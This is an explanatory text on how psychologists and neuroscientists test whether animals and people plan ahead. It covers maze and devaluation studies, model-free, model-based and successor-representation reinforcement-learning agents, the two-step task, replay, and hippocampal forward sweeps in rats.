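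A rat that only repeated what it had practised would turn back from the block and try the middle path. Tolman and Honzik reported that their rats tended to take the long path instead, which they called insight. Other psychologists soon looked for simpler explanations, and in 1937 Z. Y. Kuo asked whether forced movement might account for such results. A rat might also avoid the middle path because it leads towards the place where it has just met a block. Martinet and colleagues showed in a simulation that a fairly simple search through a map of connected places could solve the problem, but the simulation cannot show that real rats search this way.

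Similar doubts apply to maze running in general. *Place vs. Response Learning* lists three things Tolman and his colleagues thought a rat might learn: to follow a path with certain features (such as a pattern of knotholes), to turn right at the choice point, or to head for the place where the food is. Only knowing where the food is would help a rat find a new route when the old one closes.

In a classic 1946 demonstration of such knowledge, Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish trained rats to reach food by a roundabout path, then blocked it and offered 18 new paths that fanned out from the same platform. Of the 53 rats that chose a path, 19 took the one that led almost directly to where the food had been. The count covered only 12 of the paths, so about four rats would have taken the shortcut by chance.

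Duvelle and Grieves (2026), in *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, point out several problems with this result. A lamp behind the food was the only light in the room, and a rat could simply have headed towards it. The experimenters recorded a choice only when a rat ran to the end of a path, which took three and a half minutes on average. By then, every rat had explored more than one path.

The result has also been hard to repeat. Duvelle and Grieves reviewed 13 published studies containing 47 experiments and found that shortcuts were more common than chance in only 17 per cent of the experiments. In 32 per cent, the animals favoured paths next to the one they had trained on. A similar lamp guided choices in only 6 per cent, so the lamp is not a complete explanation either. But when people took the shortcut in later versions, further testing suggested they were following a visual cue.

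### First choices and reversals

In reversal learning, an animal learns which of two options brings reward. The experimenter then switches the rewarded option, and the animal has to change its choice over the following trials. An animal can reverse quickly without knowing what each option brings, so a fast reversal doesn't show that it replanned.

Suppose an animal keeps a score for each side, 8 for left and 3 for right, and always picks the side with the higher score. After the switch, each unrewarded visit to the left halves that side's score, from 8 to 4 and then to 2. The animal then goes right, finds food and keeps going right. It has reversed after two errors, by trial and error alone. An animal that understood the new arrangement might also make an error or two, because it would first have to discover the switch.

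At the first choice after the switch, the score for left is still 8, so this animal goes left. To choose correctly, it would need to learn of the change in some other way and work out what that meant for its choice. *There Is More Than One Kind of Extinction Learning* describes a procedure that gives rats this opportunity. A rat can learn that a runway no longer leads to food by running to the empty food well again and again. In latent extinction, the experimenter instead places the rat at the empty well, so it never makes an unrewarded run. If the rat is then less inclined to run, unrewarded runs cannot be the reason, although the far end of the runway may simply have become less attractive.

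First choices matter for detours too. According to *The detour paradigm in animal cognition*, most detour studies test the same animals repeatedly, and many find that they improve. An animal that gets round a barrier on its fifth attempt may have learned how on the first four. But each animal makes only one first choice, and with two options a guess is right half the time, so several animals have to be tested. If ten out of ten choose correctly, guessing is a poor explanation, because it would produce that result only about once in a thousand times.

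Card-sorting and gambling tasks, in which people adjust their choices to feedback, have another weakness. Griffiths and colleagues note that each option in these tasks has a distinctive cue. A person may therefore be responding to the cue rather than to the action's outcome.

A reversal is more informative when a devaluation test follows it, as in the experiment by Fresno and colleagues. The THC experiment used a similar design, with five days of retraining after the swap. During retraining, the rats could learn the new arrangement by trial and error, but not which lever to avoid after the meal.

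### Controls for a strong test

- The experimenter records the new choice before the animal has received any reward for making it.
- The animal has an opportunity to learn about the change without practising the new response, and a separate check shows that it did learn.
- A comparison action with similar training and rewards reveals any general effect of hunger, tiredness or activity around the food.
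- In contingency degradation, reward follows the action as often as before.
- No light, smell or familiar neighbouring path gives away the correct choice, and the correct choice differs between animals.
- Enough animals take part to make guessing an unlikely explanation.
- The experimenter takes account of how much the animal has practised the old response, because a strong habit can hide what it knows.

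## What kinds of computation can produce replanning

Even a test with all these controls shows only that an animal has used old knowledge in a new way, not how it did so. Reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies learning from reward, offers several precise possible explanations. Each takes the form of an agent, which is a procedure that stores certain quantities, uses them to choose actions and updates them as results come in. Researchers can calculate what each agent would do in a replanning test and compare this with what animals and people do.

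### Stored values and calculated values

A model-free agent keeps one number for each action. After every attempt, it adjusts the number by the rule

Q(a) ← Q(a) + α[r − Q(a)]

where a is the action, Q(a) is its stored value and r is the reward that has just followed it. The arrow means that the quantity on the right replaces the old value. The term in brackets is the reward prediction error, the difference between the reward the agent got and the reward it expected. The learning rate α lies between 0 and 1 and sets how far a single experience shifts the stored value.

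Suppose pressing the left lever brings grain worth 10, α is 0.5 and Q(left) starts at zero. Q(left) is 5 after one press, 7.5 after two and 8.75 after three, and it keeps approaching 10. This value summarizes how much reward pressing has brought, without recording that the reward was grain.

A model-based agent stores what each action leads to and works out the action's value when it has to choose:

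Q(a) = Σ p(s|a)V(s)

Here s is a state, or situation, the agent might end up in, p(s|a) is the probability that action a leads to that state, V(s) is what the state is worth now, and Σ means adding up over all the possible states. If the left lever led to grain three times in four and to nothing otherwise, its value would be 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 0 = 7.5. When a state's worth depends on what the agent can do next, the agent has to repeat the calculation for the next step, and the work grows quickly. With two actions at each step, there are 1,024 sequences of ten actions.

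*Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) describes a trade-off between model-based and model-free control. Model-based control can apply a new fact immediately to every choice the fact affects, but it is slower and takes more computation. Model-free control discards information about specific outcomes, and in a task with several steps it has to pass a change in value back from each step to the one before.

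Researchers commonly identify habits with model-free control and goal-directed actions with model-based control, but the match is imperfect. Habits as Thorndike described them would persist after contingency degradation, whereas a model-free agent that stores values for both pressing and waiting would gradually press less, because the free pellets raise the value of waiting. If waiting yielded as much reward as pressing at both levers, this agent could not give up the grain lever while continuing to press the chocolate lever, because its stored values do not distinguish grain from chocolate. A decline limited to one lever is therefore stronger evidence against model-free control than a general decline in pressing.

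### Stored predictions

A third kind of agent stores predictions about which states will follow, but keeps them apart from what those states are worth. Computer scientists call this store the successor representation. *Reward Bases* derives it from the usual definition of long-run value:

V = r + γTr + γ²T²r + … = (I + γT + γ²T² + …)r = Mr

In this formula, r lists the reward in every state and V lists the long-run value of every state. T holds the probabilities of moving from one state to another in a single step, given how the agent usually behaves. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, and I stands for the state where the agent starts. M collects everything in the brackets. For a single state s, the formula becomes

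V(s) = Σ M(s,s′)r(s′)

where M(s,s′) is the number of visits to state s′ that the agent expects after starting in s, with later visits discounted. If grain always lies two steps ahead and γ is 0.9, the entry for grain is 0.9² = 0.81. Grain worth 10 then adds 8.1 to the value of the starting state.

To choose, the agent multiplies its stored predictions by the current rewards, r, and adds up the results, without working through the steps that lead to those rewards. If a reward changes, the agent only has to update r to get the new values immediately.

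The predictions depend on the agent's habits of movement, because T does. This may help explain why the way rats had explored a maze affected how fast they later learned to find the reward. *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* models the effect this way. How people acquire such predictions is less clear. Researchers have often assumed that people learn them one step at a time, much as a model-free agent learns values, but this assumption has had little testing, according to *Trial-by-trial learning of successor representations in human behavior* (Kahn, Bassett and Daw, 2025).

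### Two changes that separate the agents

Suppose the left lever leads to room A, which contains grain worth 10, and the right lever leads to room B, which contains sugar worth 2. After long training, all three agents press left. With γ set to 1 for simplicity, the successor agent's entry for the left lever predicts one visit to room A and one helping of grain.

The experimenter first lets the subject eat grain elsewhere until grain is worth 0. The model-based agent works out that left leads to room A, which contains grain, and that grain is now worth 0. The successor agent multiplies its stored prediction of one helping of grain by 0. Both now value left at 0 and right at 2, so they press right. The model-free agent still has a value of 10 stored for left. With α at 0.5, it would have to press left and get grain three times, lowering the stored value to 5, 2.5 and then 1.25, before left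 was valued below right.

In a separate test, grain keeps its value, but the experimenter swaps the contents of the rooms. Without pressing either lever, the subject is placed directly in room A, where it finds sugar, and then in room B, where it finds grain. Back at the levers, a model-based agent knows from before that left leads to room A and has now learned that room A contains sugar, so it presses right.

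The successor agent has also learned in the rooms that a visit starting in room A includes sugar. But it still predicts grain after pressing the left lever, and it would have to travel from the lever to the room again to correct this. It presses left, and so does the model-free agent.

| Agent | Values when grain loses its worth | Choice | Values when the rooms' contents are swapped | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
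| Model-free | left 10, right 2 | left | left 10, right 2 | left |
| Successor | left 0, right 2 | right | left 10, right 2 | left |
| Model-based | left 0, right 2 | right | left 2, right 10 | right |

The result of the second test depends on whether the successor agent assigns value to the foods or to the rooms. If it assigned value to the rooms, finding sugar in room A would lower that room's value, and the agent would switch. An experimenter has to make sure that subjects treat the swap as a change in which food follows which room.

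Outcome devaluation corresponds to the first test, so it cannot distinguish a model-based agent from a successor agent. An animal that passes may know what its action produces and how much it wants the result without simulating any sequence of events as it chooses. It would count as goal-directed on the standard definition, but passing would not show that it deliberated.

### How people handle the two changes

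*The successor representation in human reinforcement learning* (Momennejad, Russek and colleagues, 2017) tested people on both kinds of change. In the first experiment, 58 people played 20 short games. In each game they saw two sequences of three states, one leading to a larger reward, and learned which starting state was better.

In the next phase, every sequence began at a middle state. In some games the experimenters swapped the rewards at the two end states, and in others they swapped which end state followed which middle state. Either change reversed which starting state was better, but people did not see the starting states again until the test, when they had up to 20 seconds to say which starting state they preferred.

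People shifted their preference less and took longer to answer after the sequence changed than after the rewards changed. In control games, where nothing changed, their preferences did not shift reliably, so forgetting cannot explain the shifts in the other games.

None of the three agents alone fits this pattern. A model-free agent would not have adjusted to either change, and a model-based agent would have adjusted equally to both. A successor agent would have ignored the change in sequence, but people partly adjusted to it. Momennejad and colleagues explained the results with a mixture of model-based control and the successor representation. The longer response times would make sense if people did the harder, step-by-step calculation mainly when the sequence had changed.

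People may simply have found the new sequences harder to learn than the new rewards. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* considers a planner that learns transitions between states more slowly than rewards as a rival explanation for the choices of 130 low-risk drinkers. In the paper's simulations, the planner's learning rate was 0.9 for rewards and 0.3 for transitions.

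Momennejad and colleagues replied first that people in their first experiment had reached the learning criterion no sooner with new rewards than with new sequences. Their second reply came from another experiment, in which people chose their own route through the rooms of a castle. It added a condition where only the rewards changed, but in a way that also changed the best choice partway along the route. This should cause trouble for a successor agent, whose predictions from the start still reflect its old choices, but not for an agent that is merely slow to learn transitions. People again adjusted best when the rewards changed but the best choice partway along did not, which favours stored predictions over slow learning of transitions as the explanation.

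*Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* notes that researchers have traditionally treated adjustment both to a change in appetite and to a change in the path or room as a sign of model-based learning. The comparison suggests that the two kinds of test measure somewhat different things, and that tests with a changed path or room reveal more about planning.

### The two-step task

A devaluation test yields only a few minutes of useful behaviour. *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) introduced a task that poses a similar problem on every trial. It has since become the most common way to measure model-based control in people.

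Seventeen people each made 201 pairs of choices in a brain scanner. They first chose between two Tibetan characters. Each character led to one of two coloured screens on 70 per cent of trials and to the other screen on the remaining 30 per cent. They then chose between two options on that screen for a chance of winning money. Each of the four second-step options had its own chance of paying, which drifted between 25 and 75 per cent, so people had to keep learning. The experimenters told them that the chances of payment would change but the links between the characters and the screens would not.

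The informative trials are those with a rare transition, whether or not the person then wins. Suppose the left character usually leads to the pink screen and the right character to the blue one. Every option and character starts with a value of 0.5. A person chooses left, lands on the blue screen and wins. Let a win count as 1 and α be 0.4.

A model-free agent raises the value of the character it chose, left, from 0.5 to 0.5 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.7. The value of right stays at 0.5, so the agent tends to choose left again.

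A model-based agent credits the blue screen, whose value rises to 0.7. The left character is now worth 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.56, and the right character is worth 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.64. The agent tends to switch to the right character because it is more likely to lead back to the blue screen.

| Last trial | Model-free agent | Model-based agent |
|---|---|---|
| Common transition, win | tends to stay | tends to stay |
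| Common transition, no win | tends to switch | tends to switch |
| Rare transition, win | tends to stay | tends to switch |
| Rare transition, no win | tends to switch | tends to stay |

People's choices showed signs of both model-free and model-based control. They were more likely to repeat a choice after a win, as a model-free agent would be, but this effect depended on whether the transition had been common or rare, as model-based control predicts. When Daw and colleagues fitted a mixture of the two agents to each person's choices, the median weight was 61 per cent on model-free values and 39 per cent on model-based ones. The mixture varied a good deal between people, and only 10 of the 17 showed the model-based pattern in the expected direction.

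Researchers had associated activity in the ventral striatum, a region deep in the brain, with model-free prediction errors. In this experiment's scans, the activity unexpectedly reflected model-based values too, and did so more strongly in people whose choices were more model-based. Daw and colleagues suggested that the two systems might exchange information during learning, with model-based predictions helping to train the stored values.

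Many theories propose that an arbitrator in the brain divides control between a habit system and a planning system. It gives control to whichever system has the less uncertain value estimates, or weighs the benefit of planning against the effort it takes. Zhang and colleagues note that there is little physiological evidence for an arbitrator. They model choice as a race between responses, in which habit sets the starting point and goals drive the rest. The model reproduced the main findings from devaluation and reversal experiments without an arbitrator. A mixture of habitual and goal-directed behaviour therefore does not by itself show that two complete systems are competing.

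### How simpler agents can look model-based

The two-step task can't distinguish a successor agent from a model-based one. As Momennejad and colleagues observe, both agents would make the same choices, because only the rewards change while the links between the characters and the screens stay fixed.

Akam and colleagues found further problems by simulating agents whose workings they knew. The first is that planning barely improves performance in the original task. Their model-based agent won on 55.7 per cent of trials, their model-free agent on 55.8 per cent, and an agent choosing at random on 50 per cent. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* also finds no benefit from planning in this version. A person who shows little sign of planning in the task may therefore be able to plan but have no reason to.

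Animals are especially likely to give up on a strategy that earns them so little, so Akam and colleagues examined a simpler version of the task in which planning earns more reward. Common transitions happened 80 per cent of the time, and each second-step state offered a single action. One state gave a reward on 80 per cent of visits and the other on 20 per cent, and these probabilities swapped every 50 trials. The model-based agent was rewarded on 64.9 per cent of trials and the model-free agent on 59.4 per cent.

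But in this version the model-free agent also produced the supposed sign of planning. When it strongly favoured one action, that action was usually the better one. The better action made two kinds of trial more likely: a common transition with a reward and a rare transition without one. The agent tended to repeat its choice after these trials because it had already strongly favoured that action. The type of transition had no effect on its learning. Akam and colleagues confirmed that this false signal disappears if the analysis accounts for a general tendency to repeat correct choices.

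Two other agents are harder to detect. One treats the last result as a cue and learns four fixed rules:

- after a reward in state a, choose action A
- after a reward in state b, choose action B
- after no reward in state a, choose action B
- after no reward in state b, choose action A

This agent never works out where an action leads. Once learned, its rules amount to habits with a more complicated trigger, yet it stays and switches on the same trials as a planner. Its choices differ from a planner's only in that events before the last trial don't affect them.

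The second agent keeps a running estimate of which state is the good one and has a fixed response to each possible estimate. Earlier trials affect its estimate, so its choices closely resemble a planner's. Akam and colleagues could distinguish the agent from a planner by fitting both models to the simulated choices, but they had ten sessions of 10,000 trials for each agent. Experiments with people usually have about 200 trials each.

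Akam and colleagues doubted that such strategies explain most of the human results. Agents need long experience to discover the regularities that make the rules work, and people take part only briefly, after the experimenters have explained the task. They were more concerned about animals, which usually train for much longer. They also cited an experiment in which people practised the two-step task extensively. A demanding second task normally disrupts model-based choices, but after this practice it no longer did. These people may have begun by planning and ended up with fixed rules that produced the same choices.

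Changing the links between actions and states makes the fixed rules useless, because a reward in state a no longer always favours action A. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* uses occasional reversals of these links, and *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle* uses reversals signalled by a cue. An agent that keeps track of the current links can still plan.

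The classic devaluation test is less open to this objection. Experimenters usually devalue the food only once or a few times, so a rat that has learned to press a lever for grain has little opportunity to learn a rule linking the devaluation to the correct lever. The two-step task gets its statistical power from many repeated trials, which let subjects learn a shortcut.

### When planners look model-free

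The opposite error is also possible. *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task* (Hare and Feher da Silva, 2020) found that people given more detailed instructions made mostly model-based choices, with little or no simple model-free influence. An early report of the work, *Model-free or muddled models in the two-stage task?* (Feher da Silva and Hare, 2018), described two versions with such instructions. Twenty-one people did a version with a story about magic carpets, and 24 did one with a story about spaceships. Both stories gave a reason for the rare transitions.

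Hare and Feher da Silva suggest that people who seem partly model-free may be planning with a mistaken picture of the task. Suppose someone believes that choosing the left character improves the chance of a win on either screen. After a rare transition and a win, this person will choose left again. The choice follows from the belief, but the analysis classifies it as model-free. Hare and Feher da Silva showed with simulations that planners with inaccurate models can look like a mixture of model-based and model-free agents, and they found evidence that many participants did misunderstand the task in important ways.

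This weakens the estimate of 61 per cent model-free control in the original experiment. It has little bearing on the devaluation results in rats, which do not depend on how rats interpret instructions. Besides correcting people's mistakes, richer instructions may have made them plan more than they otherwise would. The balance between the two kinds of control probably isn't a fixed trait. Held, Lesage and colleagues (2025) argue in *When models matter* that people adjust it to what the environment demands.

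### Updating values before the test

A model-free agent can pass a devaluation test if something revises its stored values beforehand. In Dyna, a method Daw and colleagues mention, the agent also has a model of the world. Between real choices, it uses the model to generate imaginary experiences and learns from them by the ordinary model-free rule.

In the two-room example, the agent starts with stored values of 10 for left and 2 for right. After the meal, while in its home cage, it replays pressing left, entering room A and finding grain that is now worth 0. With α at 0.5, three replays reduce the stored value of left to 1.25. When the agent returns to the levers, it picks the right lever, which now has the higher stored value. Its first choice is correct, although it did no planning when it chose.

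Replay can also repair the successor representation. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* proposes an agent that uses replay to rebuild its stored predictions. If this agent found sugar in room A and then replayed the trip there from the left lever, it would replace grain with sugar in the lever's entry. It would then pass the test with the swapped rooms, which an ordinary successor agent fails.

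*Offline replay supports planning in human reinforcement learning* reports a test of this idea with 24 people. They played a thief who chose which buildings to enter in search of money. After they learned the best route, the amounts of money in the later stages changed, and they experienced the change without going back to the start. Researchers scanned their brains during rest periods before they chose from the start again. People who showed stronger signs of replay during rest tended to adjust their first choice more. This correlation does not show that replay caused the adjustment, but it is what we would expect if updating happens before the test.

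Some evidence about timing supports the same conclusion. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* cites work in which a distracting task at the moment of choice did not affect people's adjustment to changed rewards. If they had been planning at that moment, the distraction should have interfered. In other experiments, where a change of reward also altered the best choice at an intermediate step, people did better with extra time before deciding. They may therefore have prepared some choices in advance and worked out others when they had to decide.

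Passing the test is evidence that the animal knows what the action brings, even if it relied on replay, because it could not have replayed finding grain without that knowledge. But the possibility of replay undermines the claim that the animal deliberated while it stood at the levers. An experimenter could reduce the opportunity for replay by testing sooner after the change. Devaluation by illness leaves more opportunity for replay than devaluation by a single meal, because it usually takes several pairings with long intervals between them.

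### A planner trained by a model-free rule

Jane Wang and colleagues provided a more radical example in 2018. They trained a recurrent neural network, a network of simple connected units whose activity carries over from one moment to the next, so it could keep a trace of its recent choices, the states they led to and the rewards it received. A model-free rule adjusted the connections over many rounds of the two-step task, strengthening whatever had led to more reward than expected.

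The researchers then froze the connections so that the training rule could no longer change them. The network still adapted from trial to trial through changes in its activity alone. Its choices showed the model-based pattern, in that it tended to switch after a win that followed a rare transition. Its prediction errors also reflected the structure of the task, as ventral striatum activity had in the experiment by Daw and colleagues.

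"Model-free" describes the rule that trained this network, not what the network does once trained. Over many rounds, the rule favoured connections that made good use of the links between actions and states, and the network came to carry some information about those links. Whether this amounts to a model is partly a matter of definition. Akam and colleagues reserve the term "model-based" for agents that predict the next state from the action they are considering. But they also regard an estimate of which state is currently the good one as a kind of world model, and suggest that model-based and model-free may be better thought of as ends of a spectrum.

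The network had practised many versions of a single task. A rat that passes its first devaluation test has had no such practice with levers, but it has eaten its fill many times and has often had to look for a different food afterwards. That experience might train its brain in much the same way, and lever-press counts can't rule this out. To find out whether an animal looks ahead when it chooses, researchers have to examine the moment of choice directly, for example by recording sequences of activity in the hippocampus.

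## Signs that an animal is deliberating

A rat at a junction in a maze sometimes runs straight through, and sometimes stops and looks down one path and then the other before setting off. Psychologists in the 1930s named this pausing and looking "vicarious trial and error". *Vicarious trial and error* (Redish, 2016) explains that the name implied the rat was thinking about the future, and so trying out the paths without running down them. This behaviour happens while the animal is choosing, whereas a changed choice could have been prepared in advance.

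### Looking back and forth

Tolman saw the behaviour in rats that had to choose between a black door leading to a reward and a white door leading to an empty room. According to *A Robotic Approach to Understanding the Role and the Mechanism*, the rats turned their heads from door to door more often as they began to learn, and less often once their performance had settled.

Later experiments found the same pattern when the reward moved. In *The neural substrates of deliberative decision making*, Bett, Allison and colleagues (2012) repeatedly moved a reward. Rats with undamaged brains looked back and forth more before finding its new location than on later trials. *The ventral midline thalamus coordinates prefrontal–hippocampal neural synchrony* describes an experiment by Steiner and Redish in which the behaviour appeared when the experimenters switched the rewarded arm of a T-shaped maze.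 The behaviour was also more common when rats had to head for a place than when they could repeat the same turn.

Rats behave similarly in a version of the two-step task. Hasz and Redish (2018), in a *Corrigendum* to an earlier paper, report that at the first choice, rats looked back and forth less often as they repeated a choice. At the second choice, they did so more often only after an unexpected transition.

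According to *What Behavioral Abilities Emerged at Key Milestones in Human Brain Evolution?*, animals also look back and forth more when a choice is difficult because the outcomes are nearly equal or the evidence conflicts. People behaved similarly in *Vicarious Trial-and-Error Is Enhanced During Deliberation in Human Virtual Navigation*, where they moved through a virtual environment and accepted or skipped a series of offers. They paused for longer, turned further and changed direction more when an offer was close to the point at which they would switch from accepting to skipping.

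We would expect all this if the animals were deliberating, but they could also move their heads for other reasons. A rat has to look at two doors to see which is black, and it may need to look more carefully before it has learned that colour matters. It might also hesitate because it has learned two responses of similar strength and neither quickly overrides the other.

### When deliberation is worth the time

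Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray (2011), in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, offer an explanation of why deliberation should fade with practice. In their model, the habit system is fast and the goal-directed system is accurate but slow. The agent deliberates about an action only if

VPI > R̄τ

VPI, the value of perfect information, is how much the agent can expect to gain from learning the action's true value. R̄ is the average reward the agent has been earning per second, and τ is how many seconds deliberation takes. The right-hand side is therefore the reward the agent gives up by waiting.

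Information is valuable only if it could change the choice. Suppose an agent's habit system assigns left a value of 10 and gives right an equal chance of being worth 0 or 12. The agent would normally go left, because right is worth 6 on average. If it learned that right was worth 12, it would switch and gain 2, but if right was worth 0, it would still go left. The expected value of the information is therefore 0.5 × 2 = 1. If the average reward is 0.2 per second and deliberation takes two seconds, the agent gives up 0.4 by waiting. This is less than 1, so it deliberates.

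After more practice, the habit system might estimate the value of going right as either 5 or 7. Both are below the 10 for going left, so the information has no value and the agent goes left at once. It would also go left at once in the original situation if it had been receiving 1 unit of reward per second, because it would then lose 2 units by waiting.

In Keramati and colleagues' simulation of outcome devaluation, deliberation time fell to zero after about 100 training trials. An agent trained for 40 trials changed its behavior as soon as the food lost its value, but one trained for 240 did not. The heavily trained agent started deliberating again later in the extinction test, because without food coming it had less and less to lose by waiting, and the stored values of its two actions drew closer together. The model predicts that heavily trained animals will slow down some time after a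 devaluation, while briefly trained ones will take as long to choose as before.

In the model, if two levers bring equally attractive foods, the levers' stored values stay close, and the agent keeps deliberating however long it trains. This fits the experiment in which rats given two actions and two foods stayed sensitive to devaluation after extensive practice. The model predicts that the rats would form a habit if one food were much better than the other.

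The model also reproduces some results on human response times. In a reversal task, people responded more slowly while working out the rule than while applying it, and slowed down again after the rule changed. In other experiments, people took longer when they had more options, but practice removed the difference. The match is imperfect, because each extra option adds the same amount of time in the model, whereas in people, going from two options to four adds about as much time as going from four to eight.

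Slow responses don't have to come from deliberation, though. Keramati and colleagues consider whether an uncertain habit system alone could cause the hesitation. They argue against this because, in the reversal task, the time before people started to move varied but the time they took to complete the movement didn't. But a race between two habits of similar strength, like the race between responses that Zhang and colleagues modelled, could also delay the start of a movement without slowing it. Response times can therefore show when a choice is hard without showing whether the animal is considering where each path leads.

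### Forward sweeps in the hippocampus

The hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, contains place cells, each of which fires mostly when the rat is in a particular part of a familiar environment. Researchers who record many place cells at once can estimate the rat's location from their firing alone. They first measure how often each cell fires in each location, and then apply Bayes' rule:

p(x|s) ∝ p(x) × p(s₁|x) × p(s₂|x) × …

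Here x is a location, and s₁, s₂ and so on are the firing of each cell during a brief window. The term p(s₁|x) is the probability of the first cell's firing if the rat were at x, and p(x) is the probability of that location before taking the firing into account. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and the researchers scale the results so that the probabilities of all locations add up to 1. Multiplying the terms assumes that the cells fire independently of one another given the location. *On the use of cognitive maps* (Johnson, 2008) calls this assumption controversial.

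Suppose the rat is equally likely to be at a junction or in the left arm. One cell fires in 80 per cent of windows when the rat is in the left arm and in 10 per cent when it is at the junction. If that cell fires, the probability that the rat is in the left arm is 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.1), or about 89 per cent. If a second cell with the same preferences also fires, the probability rises to 0.64 ÷ (0.64 + 0.01), or about 98 per cent.

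The decoded location is usually close to the rat's actual location. Johnson and Redish (2007), in *Neural Ensembles in CA3 Transiently Encode Paths Forward of the Animal*, found that it sometimes moved ahead of the rat while the rat was deciding. They recorded 237 cells in three rats. One maze had a series of four junctions, and its food stayed on the same side all day. The other had a single junction, and a high or low tone on each lap signaled which side had the food.

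When a rat paused at the last junction, the decoded location moved ahead of it, first down one arm and then down the other. Johnson reports that these sweeps lasted 0.15 seconds on average, happened about 0.7 times per lap, and took up about 9 per cent of the rats' time at the junction. They went forwards much more than backwards and did not spread into both arms at once. They tended to go in the direction the rat was moving, but some went left while the rat moved right, so the rat's movement cannot fully explain them. Sweeps also occurred after a wrong turn, when the rat did not hear the sound that would have confirmed a correct one. The decoded location then moved on towards the feeder or back towards the other arm.

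A decoded location that doesn't match the rat's real one might be a mistake. Johnson suggests checking whether the cells' activity is consistent with a single location. If cells that normally fire together in the left arm all fire while the rat is at the junction, their activity represents the left arm coherently. Random firing would mix cells that normally fire in different parts of the maze.

In the maze with four junctions, the sweeps went down both arms during the early laps. With practice, sweeps down the unrewarded arm became less common, and later all sweeps declined as the rats spent less time at the junction. In the maze with the tones, sweeps down both arms continued throughout the session, and the pauses did not get shorter. The model of Keramati and colleagues easily explains the first result. It can explain the second if the rats remained unsure what the tones meant. That is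 plausible for at least one rat, which chose correctly on only 63 per cent of laps.

These sweeps differ from the replay that might update an animal's values before a test. Replay in these mazes occurred mainly at the feeders, along with brief bursts of activity called sharp-wave ripples. The sweeps occurred during theta, a rhythm of roughly eight cycles per second that is prominent when rats move, and Johnson found no sharp-wave ripples at the junction.

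### Do the sweeps affect the choice?

In *Constant sub-second cycling between representations of possible futures in the hippocampus*, Kay, Chung and colleagues (2020) recorded place cells in rats choosing between the left and right arms of a forked maze without any cue. As the rats approached the fork, their hippocampal activity sometimes switched between representing one arm and the other on successive theta cycles, about every eighth of a second. Individual cells showed signs of this alternation more often when a choice lay ahead than when the rat was coming back from the fork.

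The alternation was also common when rats were running fast without turning their heads, so it can occur without visible hesitation. The decoded activity did not reliably predict which arm the rat would take. It could still play a part in the choice, because a rat that compares two arms has to represent the one it rejects, but something else could also make the decision.

*Multiple time-scales of decision-making in the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex* reports that other neural activity in both regions does predict which way a rat will go while it is still in the central corridor. This activity unfolds over the whole run rather than within a single theta cycle, and it could reflect a decision the rat has already made. Bett and colleagues found more direct evidence of a cause: rats with damage to the hippocampus chose less accurately when the reward moved from place to place. But such damage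 affects the rat's memory for places as well as any sweeps, so it cannot show which of the two the rat needed.

To show that sweeps cause choices, an experimenter would have to block or redirect the sweeps while the rat is choosing, without damaging its map of the maze, and find that the choice changes.

### Controlling the representation of a remote place

In *Volitional activation of remote place representations with a hippocampal brain-machine interface* (2023), Lai, Tanaka and colleagues asked whether rats can control which place their hippocampus represents. They used a brain-machine interface, which turns recorded brain activity into commands for a device, in this case a virtual reality display around a rat on a treadmill.

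The rats first ran on a treadmill to reach a series of visible markers in a virtual arena, and received a liquid reward at each one. The researchers used these runs to train a neural network to decode each rat's location from its hippocampal activity. They then disconnected the treadmill. In the first task, the display moved the rat to whatever location the network decoded, so the rat could reach a marker only by producing activity that represented places other than where it was.

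Three rats succeeded, and a fourth failed both this task and the next. The successful rats took 15.1 seconds on average to reach a marker, including a few seconds added by the decoding, compared with 6.9 seconds by running. The same paths would have taken much longer to reach randomly reassigned markers, so the rats were not just producing random locations until they hit the right one. They were free to run during the task, but in 10 of 161 trials they stayed still, and they reached the marker in all 10.

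In the second task, the rat stayed at the centre of the arena, and its hippocampal activity moved an object. The rat received reward for as long as the object touched the marker. There were 38 periods of at least eight seconds in which the rat did not move the treadmill, and in 34 of them it was steering the object to the marker or holding it there.

Lai and colleagues call this control volitional, by which they mean flexible, goal-directed and model-based. The rats adapted their activity whenever the marker moved, but the experiment included neither outcome devaluation nor contingency degradation. The marker was also always visible, so the sight of it might have triggered a memory of the place where it stood. Turning towards the marker would not have been enough to produce this activity, because place cells represent a position in the arena, not a direction from the rat.

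In a 2025 experiment reported in *Closed-loop modulation of remote hippocampal representations with neurofeedback*, rats earned reward for producing brain activity that represented a location the experimenters had chosen, without any cue showing which location it was. They learned to do this and could switch when the target changed. Their activity typically jumped straight to the target without sweeping along a path. A visible marker can't explain this result, but reward may have strengthened the pattern of brain activity much as it strengthens a lever press. A devaluation test would help to settle whether the rats produced the activity for the sake of the reward.

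Neither experiment shows that rats control the fast sweeps at a junction. The network used by Lai and colleagues combined activity over 1.5 or 5 seconds, at least ten times as long as an average sweep. The researchers say it is still unknown whether rats control fast sequences.

### Imagined futures or retrieved memories

If a rat's hippocampus represents the left arm while the rat is standing at the junction, the rat may be imagining the left arm. The best evidence for this comes from people. The hippocampus is critical for human imagination, and Lai and colleagues cite recordings in which individual human hippocampal cells responded similarly when people watched a video clip and when they later recalled it. In the first interface task, rats produced activity for remote places that resembled their activity when they had been there. They could also sustain the activity for a remote place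 for several seconds, about as long as a person might spend picturing it. If rats and people use a similar mechanism, and conscious experience accompanies it in people, the same may be true in rats.

However, memory retrieval could produce the same activity without any experience. *From Focused Thought to Reveries* describes a robot memory system that stores the order of places along each path. When the robot looks left, the first place on the left triggers the memory of the next, and so on down the path. When it looks right, the same process runs through the places on the right until it reaches the goal, and the robot can then choose that path. This chain of recall produces something like forward sweeps and uses them to make a choice, but no step requires the robot to experience the places it recalls.

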